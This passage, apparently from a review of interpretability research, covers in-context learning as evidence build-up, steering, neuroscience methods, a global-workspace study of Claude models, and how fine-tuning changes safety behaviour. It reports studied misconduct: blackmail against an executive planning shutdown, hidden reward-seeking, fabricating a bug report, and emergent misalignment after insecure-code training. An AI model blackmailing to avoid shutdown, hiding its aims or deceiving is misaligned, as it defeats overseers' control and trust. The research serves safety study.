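N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

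For the relabelling task with a prior of 1%, the turning point is (4.6/0.6)² ≈ 59 examples. Steering worth +2 reduces the gap from 4.6 to 2.6 and lowers the turning point to about 19 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of rotated labels | With steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 6% | 33% |
| 20 | 13% | 52% |
| 60 | 51% | 89% |
| 128 | 90% | 98% |

The same steering adds 6 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and 39 with 20. Someone who tested it only on a short prompt might conclude that it has little effect.

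### Five questionnaires

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires, each with 1,000 yes-or-no items about whether the model would make a given statement. Three described the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two described forms of moral nihilism. In each questionnaire, "yes" fitted the persona for half of the items, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 items answered as the persona would, followed by a new item.

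The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, the researchers averaged the probability of the fitting answer over 100 randomly assembled prompts. They fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each questionnaire. In ten-fold cross-validation, they fitted the formula to the results at about nine-tenths of the steering strengths, predicted the results at the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted the results at every strength once.

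| Test | Correlation between prediction and model |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of the five questionnaires | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relabelling of financial news | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits with a high prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |

The predicted turning points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The 70-billion-weight Llama model needed only a few examples to match a persona, far fewer than the smaller models.

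In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's S-curve held only for steering strengths from −3 to 3 in the three dark-triad sets and from −1.5 to 1.5 in the other two. With stronger steering, the probability of each answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering worked in only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The cross-validation left out steering strengths, so it mostly tested whether the formula could interpolate between neighbouring strengths it had been fitted to. It did not test whether the formula could predict results for a new questionnaire, or for long prompts from short ones. Many smooth curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 would also correlate well with one another. The correlation for turning points is more informative because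 it measures how well the formula predicts where the change happens.

The gradual build-up of evidence may help explain why very long prompts can make a model less likely to refuse requests, so developers should test safeguards with the longest prompts they allow.

Calculating the turning point from measurements on short prompts would take less computation than measuring it on long ones, but a small error in the exponent can change the result considerably. In the relabelling example, suppose the evidence were 0.755N^0.4 instead of 0.6N^0.5. Both formulas predict a probability of 6% after ten examples, and they differ by less than half a percentage point after five, but the turning point would be at 91 examples instead of 59. A useful test would therefore fit the formula to short prompts alone and check how well it predicts results on long ones.

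### What a good fit can establish

The formula is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. It would fit equally well if its terms were called "bias" and "influence" instead of "prior" and "evidence". The experiments do support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add up on the scale of log odds. This result is substantive because the two effects could have interfered with each other, or steering could have stopped mattering once the prompt contained any examples.

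The averages don't show how the model behaves on a single prompt. If the model switched abruptly on every prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average over 100 prompts would still be a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages best, and compare this with findings that groups of people can behave optimally even when individuals do not.

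Some theoretical work also supports the Bayesian reading. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) analyses a model trained on many kinds of task and argues that its errors on a prompt are limited by Bayesian uncertainty about which task the prompt presents. Such results depend on assumptions about the training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a similar proof from 2022 concerned an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial sequence, and does not show that ordinary prompts trigger Bayesian inference. It accepts that small transformers can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but adds that this agreement does not make training itself a Bayesian calculation over the weights.

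Steering gives better evidence about the inside of a model than the behavioural curves do, because it intervenes on the model's activations. Adding a direction at one layer shifted the answers as predicted at many prompt lengths. This suggests that something at that layer acts like log odds, at least for weak steering. To show that it represents the model's belief, researchers would also need to find that, without steering, activity along this direction grows as N^(1−α) with the number of examples N.

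### The shape of beliefs

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues looked at the internal activity more closely and found that straight directions describe it only partly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Because the mean and spread of the numbers are known, the model's "belief" about them can be compared with the true values.

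Sarfati and colleagues recorded the model's activity for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The activity lay along a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation instead, the activity followed another curve. Simple probes could identify the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented a higher mean everywhere.

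The curvature matters for steering because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Sarfati and colleagues moved the activity for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the activity for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread, which they meant to leave unchanged, had become much too large. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100.

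This need not contradict the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, since a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. It would also explain why the formula breaks down under strong steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the text that steered models produce. Stronger steering increased the preference for the target concept but made the output less coherent, mainly once the activity left the region where the model works normally. However, Sarfati and colleagues studied only number sequences, and they steered at the last layer, where activity is expected to mirror the predictions because the model calculates its output directly from it. Whether the personas also lie on curves remains to be tested. Several of the same people also worked on both studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

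The number sequences also allow a comparison with Bayes' rule. Sarfati and colleagues showed the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. A Bayesian observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging distribution would average the whole list, so after 300 of the new numbers they would still expect a mean of about 392. The model moved to the new mean quickly, but its predicted spread widened at the switch and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. When the mean alternated many times, the model adapted faster at later switches.

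The model therefore does not behave like that observer. An observer who expects occasional changes would also adapt quickly, so the result does not rule out every Bayesian account. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues report another departure from simple counting in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*. In tasks borrowed from psychology, language models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices.

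Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher who can choose the prior and the discount after seeing the results can fit a wide range of behaviour. The prediction about the time to the switch is a better test than another close fit, because it follows from assumptions they had already fixed.

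## Methods from neuroscience for studying how networks decide

Language models can build up evidence over the examples in a prompt, and animals do something similar when a scene is too noisy to judge at a glance. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to watch a patch of moving red and green dots. In each trial, a cue told the monkeys whether to report which way most of the dots moved or which colour was more common, so they had to use one feature and ignore the other.

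Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible decisions, contained evidence about both motion and colour whichever question the monkey was answering. This suggests that the brain does not block the irrelevant feature early on. The researchers then trained an artificial network on the same task to find out how it could select the relevant feature.

### Fixed-point analysis

They used a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself:

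h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h is the activity of all the units, x is the input, and F applies the same weights at every step. The activity at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and over time it traces a path. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby paths approach. Hopfield's stored memories are the simplest kind of attractor, separate points where the activity stops changing.

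In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a general method for finding such states in a trained network, *Opening the Black Box*. For a network that runs in discrete steps, it works as follows:

1. Hold the input constant and measure how far the activity moves in one step, using q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|².
2. Start from many states that the network visits during the task, and use gradient descent to reduce q. This changes the activity h and leaves the weights alone. Where q reaches zero, the network stays put, so h is a fixed point. Where q is merely tiny, the activity moves very slowly.
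3. Close to such a point, replace the network with a linear approximation, δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t), where δ is a small displacement from the point and J is the matrix of F's derivatives.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of J. Each is the factor by which a displacement in one particular direction grows or shrinks per step.

After n steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has changed by a factor of λⁿ. It halves in about 69 steps if λ = 0.99 and in under 7 if λ = 0.9. If λ is above 1, the displacement grows and the network moves away from the point.

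### Accumulating evidence along a line

In the network trained on the dots, the fixed points formed a line. The eigenvalue along the line was close to 1, and displacements in other directions died away. Such a line attractor can hold a running total of the evidence, because the activity can rest anywhere on the line and new evidence pushes it towards one end or the other. The end that the activity approaches determines the choice.

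The quality of the memory affects the decision. Suppose that each step provides a signal of 0.1 in favour of the right answer, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single step would give the right answer 54% of the time. After 100 steps, the results depend on how much of the total the network keeps:

| Share kept per step | Total halves after | Correct after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
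| 100% | Never | 84% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 83% |
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 67% |

A network with the leakiest memory in effect decides on the last few steps alone.

The analysis also revealed how the network ignored the irrelevant feature. Both motion and colour pushed the activity off the line, but the relevant push moved the activity along the line as it faded, while the irrelevant one faded without doing so. A simplified version has three numbers: the position on the line, the motion push and the colour push. Both pushes halve at every step, and whatever the relevant push loses is added to the position. If motion is relevant, a motion push of 2 and a colour push of −6 move the position from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and eventually 2. If colour is relevant, the same pushes eventually move it to −6. Recordings of the activity would show both features in both cases, as the recordings from the monkeys did.

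The resemblance does not establish that monkeys use this mechanism. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted simple dynamical models to recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with the question. The other relied on subtle changes in the inputs to the prefrontal cortex. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) found that networks with the simplest kind of recurrent connectivity can only change their inputs, and that changing the recurrent dynamics requires richer connections. An experimenter can determine which mechanism an artificial network uses by inspecting its inputs and recurrent weights separately.

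### Shared motifs and other kinds of memory

Networks that learn several tasks can reuse such structures. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring-shaped attractor, where each position represents an angle. Other motifs included decision boundaries and rotations. When the units could only have positive activity, each motif depended on a cluster of units, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. Networks that had already learned some tasks could learn a new one quickly by recombining motifs.

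Networks can also store a memory without a fixed point. An eigenvalue of almost exactly 1 requires finely tuned weights, and *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes trained networks that instead store a value in the size of a fading oscillation. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, to which Tanaka's group contributed, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) identified two mechanisms in networks that have to remember a cue through a delay. In one, the activity drifts through a region of slow points, and in the other it runs round a closed loop. They also derived how the largest learning rate at which a network can still learn the task depends on the length of the delay, and checked this by training tens of thousands of networks. So two networks with the same test score can remember in different ways, and may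 fail differently when the delay is longer than any they trained on.

Fixed-point analysis suits networks that apply the same operation repeatedly. A transformer passes each token through a series of different layers, so it has no single repeated operation under which its activity could settle. Researchers who study language models have therefore borrowed theories and experimental approaches from neuroscience more than this technique.

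### A global workspace in a language model

People cannot report most of what their brains do. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed into a model of neurons, attributes this to how widely information spreads in the brain. Specialised processes run in parallel and largely in isolation. A few of their results enter a shared workspace that many other processes can access, and only those results are available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

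Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for something similar in their own models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), they began with the property easiest to measure, whether the model is ready to put a piece of information into words. They asked how a small change in the activity h at layer ℓ and position t would affect the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

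J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activity vector by this matrix and then applying the model's usual conversion into token scores produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. The averaging picks out what an activity pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one text.

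The lens assigns a direction of activity to every token. Only about 25 of these directions were active above chance at any moment. The researchers call activity built from such small sets the J-space, and it accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two directions:

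h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", c contains the strength of the activity along each direction, and σ swaps the two strengths. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, strengths of 5 and 1 become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activity stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

In 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

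Directions chosen for their effect on words can also be expected to change words, so Gurnee and colleagues located the unspoken concepts differently, by averaging activity over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space carried only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

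Different operations can use the same direction. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such operations, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked well for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

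### What does not pass through the workspace

The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Spanish with French in the workspace while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in two forms, and the swap affected only one.

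Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but under the heaviest version of the intervention it dropped to almost zero on tasks that required reasoning through an unspoken intermediate step. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. A model that writes down its reasoning apparently depends less on holding it internally, so someone monitoring the model would want to examine both its written reasoning and its internal state.

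The researchers also tested the workspace by blending the input for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. When the model was given lists of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at any moment.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of such all-or-none switching, which is a signature of conscious access in brains. In an invited reply in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the study a landmark but also list differences between brains and transformers. Recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer only passes activity forwards, though its layers and the text it has already written may partly compensate. A transformer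 also has no body, and its weights do not change during a conversation. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. In the same commentary collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues of Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI, remain very uncertain about this and about parts of the case for a workspace.

### Reading a model's unspoken reactions

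Anthropic mainly hopes to use the lens in safety testing, where a model's reasoning may not appear in its output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model seemed to have detected that the situation was staged.

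When Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 directions for words of the second kind, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Part of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, so a clean result in such a test overstates how well the model would behave in a real situation. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment covers six versions of one scenario, and the researchers chose the words from those same six prompts.

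They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from the scoring system used in its training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens output at the start of the model's answers, even on neutral prompts such as a multiplication question, and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older method that skips the averaged matrix, showed neither word. But the researchers who ran this test knew the aim, so they knew which words to count. A test in which auditors must discover an unknown aim would better show how the lens would perform on a new model.

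The words the lens lists are hard to interpret. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged scenario, when Opus 4.5 correctly identified fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug to report. An alarm triggered by "fake" would go off both when the model detects deception and when it deceives. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so readers cannot tell from it who is deceiving whom. It also covers only concepts with single-token names, and some of its lists make no sense to human readers. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised misconduct might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does.

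Their last experiment used the lens to check a training method. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated result, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The training had strengthened directions for words about ethics and reflection. Removing those directions raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test of deception, removing them reversed only part of the improvement.

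### Are single neurons readable after all?

The J-space consists of directions that each involve many units. Most interpretability researchers have looked for such directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and so seemed too hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) therefore used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a small language model instead of interpreting its neurons one by one.

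On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and colleagues presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now argues that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified on 30 October that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

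Cammarata calls the general pattern, in which a neuron starts with one concept and branches out to related ones, recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

In 2023, an automated method that he worked on at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The blogger thezvi,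 in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. They involve different models, tools and criteria.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, objects most directly to Cammarata's definition of a single meaning, which he considers too loose. He does not regard the essay as a significant update to the field, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. With enough ingenuity, people can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a description such as "V shapes" is worth more if it correctly predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new pictures, including ones chosen to prove it wrong. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

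An accurate dictionary of neurons would still not explain what a network does with them. Nanda worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. The unexplained 2% to 4% of poles could also matter, since in a model with a million neurons and two poles each, they would number 40,000 to 80,000. If a behaviour depended on 20 poles, and each independently had a 90% chance of a clear meaning, all 20 would have clear meanings only 12% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues' measurements also suggest that neurons are not the units in which the workspace operates. The next feedforward layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it did not preferentially amplify the outputs of single neurons.

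### The microprocessor objection

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

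Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong. They carry out basic operations that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the screen, looked for correlations between transistors, and reduced the activity to a few main patterns. Some patterns matched real signals, such as the chip's clock. But none of the analyses recovered how the chip is organised, including its registers, its arithmetic unit and the sequence in which it fetches and executes instructions.

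Jonas and Kording could record everything in their simulated chip, intervene on it exactly and repeat their experiments. The usual reply, that artificial networks offer these advantages over brains, therefore does not answer their criticism, though it is a good reply to complaints about noisy brain recordings.

A better answer is that researchers can use this access to test specific predictions. Disabling a transistor shows only that a game needs it, which is consistent with many wrong theories. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", their theory predicted that the answer would change to 6, and the replacement would probably not have produced a 6 if the theory were wrong. Fixed-point analysis similarly gives a linear approximation that can predict where the activity will go next. Researchers can also repeat a network's training, which they cannot do with a finished chip.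 Allen-Zhu and Li retrained a language model on differently worded biographies and found out why it stored facts in one way or another.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. The small transformer that adds on a circle is one such system. Part of their objection still applies to the workspace study, because the swap shows that the model passes "spider" on to some later computation, but not how that computation produces eight.

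Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They can test the Jacobian lens on open models, and Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on one.

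## Fine-tuning: what safety training changes and when misconduct appears

After its main training, called pretraining, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on examples that include refusals of dangerous requests. This changes its behaviour a great deal, but the change alone does not show whether the model has lost its dangerous abilities or only stopped using them. Fine-tuning can also make a well-behaved model worse. Some models that learned to give bad advice on one subject began to misbehave on others, and several researchers have described this change as a phase transition.

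### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to have a known ability, fine-tuned them on a related task, and looked for the original ability inside them. In the main experiment, the transformers learned to count letters in strings produced by a random grammar, mostly the letter a during pretraining and only b during fine-tuning.

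In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the a's and add 1 instead of counting the b's. This shortcut gives the right answer for "abbab", which has two a's and three b's, but for "abbb" it gives 2 instead of 3. Models that had rarely been trained to count b's in pretraining learned the shortcut and failed on strings without this pattern.

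Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If f(x) is the old ability, here the number of a's in the string x, the fine-tuned model computes

g(f(x)), with g(n) = n + 1

and only g is new. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate activity. Pruning, which removes selected neurons, even brought the old behaviour back. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count a's again, and it got worse at the new task. In a parallel experiment, the researchers compiled a counting program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly how the original ability worked. After gentle fine-tuning, this model's attention still went to the letter a.

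Stronger fine-tuning did more damage. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe became less accurate in models that had rarely been trained to count b's, so fine-tuning can weaken an existing ability.

The researchers also tested language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a control model whose pretraining had contained none. Another language model judged the stories, and some of its verdicts were probably wrong, because it found twists in 12% of the control model's stories before that model had trained on any. The comparison still suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept much of the ability, rather like the image generators whose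 abilities ordinary prompts did not show.

### Safe and unsafe requests inside a model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial language to study refusals. Each request combines an operation with an object, and its safety depends on both. For example, asking how to design a bicycle is safe, and so is asking about the history of bombs, but asking how to design a bomb is not. Small transformers learned to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token. The researchers compared three methods of safety fine-tuning: imitating preferred answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and unlearning, which also makes unwanted answers less probable.

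They then averaged the model's activity over safe requests (μ_S) and over unsafe ones (μ_U), and calculated for each request's activity a

τ = |a − μ_U| − |a − μ_S|

This measure is positive when the activity lies closer to the safe average. After safety fine-tuning, the two kinds of request formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Stronger methods moved the clusters further apart. The researchers found similar clusters in two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

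Safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. If W is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W + ΔW is the same matrix afterwards, ΔW had a strong effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. It also pushed activity mostly in directions that W could not produce, which would explain the separate clusters. To test whether ΔW causes the refusals, the researchers replaced it with αΔW. With α above 1, the model trained by imitation, the weakest of the three methods, was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and did as well as before on safe requests.

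In both studies, fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. Such a change can be undone, sometimes by accident, because fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose may remove a safeguard. Requests that got past the safety training produced internal activity similar to that of safe requests, so the weight change ΔW had little effect on it.

### Removing an ability earlier in training

More recent work confirms that suppressed abilities can persist, but shows that this depends on how developers suppress them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model can behave like an ideal model that lacks the unwanted ability and still retain the ability in latent form. Distillation, which trains another model to imitate the first one's outputs, discarded the latent ability and kept the desired behaviour. This makes sense if the ability remains in the first model's weights but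 has little effect on its outputs.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model on filtered data. The model was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. However, unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents can discard too much useful text.

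Other methods act during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the model stores unwanted knowledge mainly in a designated set of weights, which the developers then delete. Recovering the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict data filtering. Among models with equal general knowledge, though, the method did about as well as a weaker filter. *DETER* (2026) proposes alternating ordinary pretraining with steps that suppress the unwanted ability. The wrapper finding therefore applies mainly to safeguards that developers add at the end of training.

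### From insecure code to general misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised AI ruling over humans or gave harmful advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts according to human values and intentions, which is why this behavior is called emergent misalignment.

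The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the controls, the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The effect apparently depends on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions.

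Training on bad advice causes more misconduct than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of questions on other subjects after training on harmful medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the rates ranged from about 17% to 35%, while training on good advice about the same subjects rarely caused misconduct.

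A common explanation is that the model can already play a bad character and fine-tuning brings that character out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* examined the internal features that changed most. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play became stronger, while those for refusal and empathy became weaker. But most of the features that changed had no clear connection to alignment, and the researchers sorted the features by hand.

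*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers stronger evidence because it identified the relevant part of the model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervened on it, using random directions as controls. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be after it. Both results fit the wrapper account, since a small change that redirects existing abilities can have broad effects.

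### A sudden turn in a small adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted a system simple enough to follow step by step. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, the adapter. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the adapted matrix acts on an activity vector h as

W′h = Wh + α b(a · h)

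Training adjusts only the vectors a and b, while the scale α stays fixed. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, that means 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter adds the direction b to the activity, scaled by how well h matches a. This resembles activation steering, except that the strength depends on the input.

A single adapter of this kind was enough to cause broad misconduct. To see how its direction changed during training, Turner and colleagues compared each vector v(t) with its values five steps earlier and later, using the cosine of the angle between

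v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses. They found a sharp turn within a narrow window of training steps, together with a peak in gradient size. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the change was visible in the weights and in the model's behaviour, across several model families and sizes.

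### Comparing the answers themselves

Adapter weights do not reveal what changes in a model's answers. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, had already developed a way to detect sudden changes in the outputs without choosing an order parameter in advance. It compares the probabilities of answers before and after each point in training and looks for peaks in the difference. One measure of the difference between two distributions p and q is the total variation distance:

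D = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible answers x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose we sort answers only into aligned and misaligned, and the misaligned share rises from 5% to 40% between two checkpoints. Then

D = ½ (|0.40 − 0.05| + |0.60 − 0.95|) = 0.35

Someone guessing from a single answer which of the two checkpoints produced it would be right at most 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

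In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch applied this approach to emergent misalignment. They wrote order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had a language model score the answers. They could then calculate how much of the total change each order parameter captures. An invented example shows how this works:

| Kind of answer | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
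|---|---|---|
| Aligned and long | 90% | 10% |
| Aligned and short | 5% | 50% |
| Misaligned and long | 5% | 5% |
| Misaligned and short | 0% | 35% |

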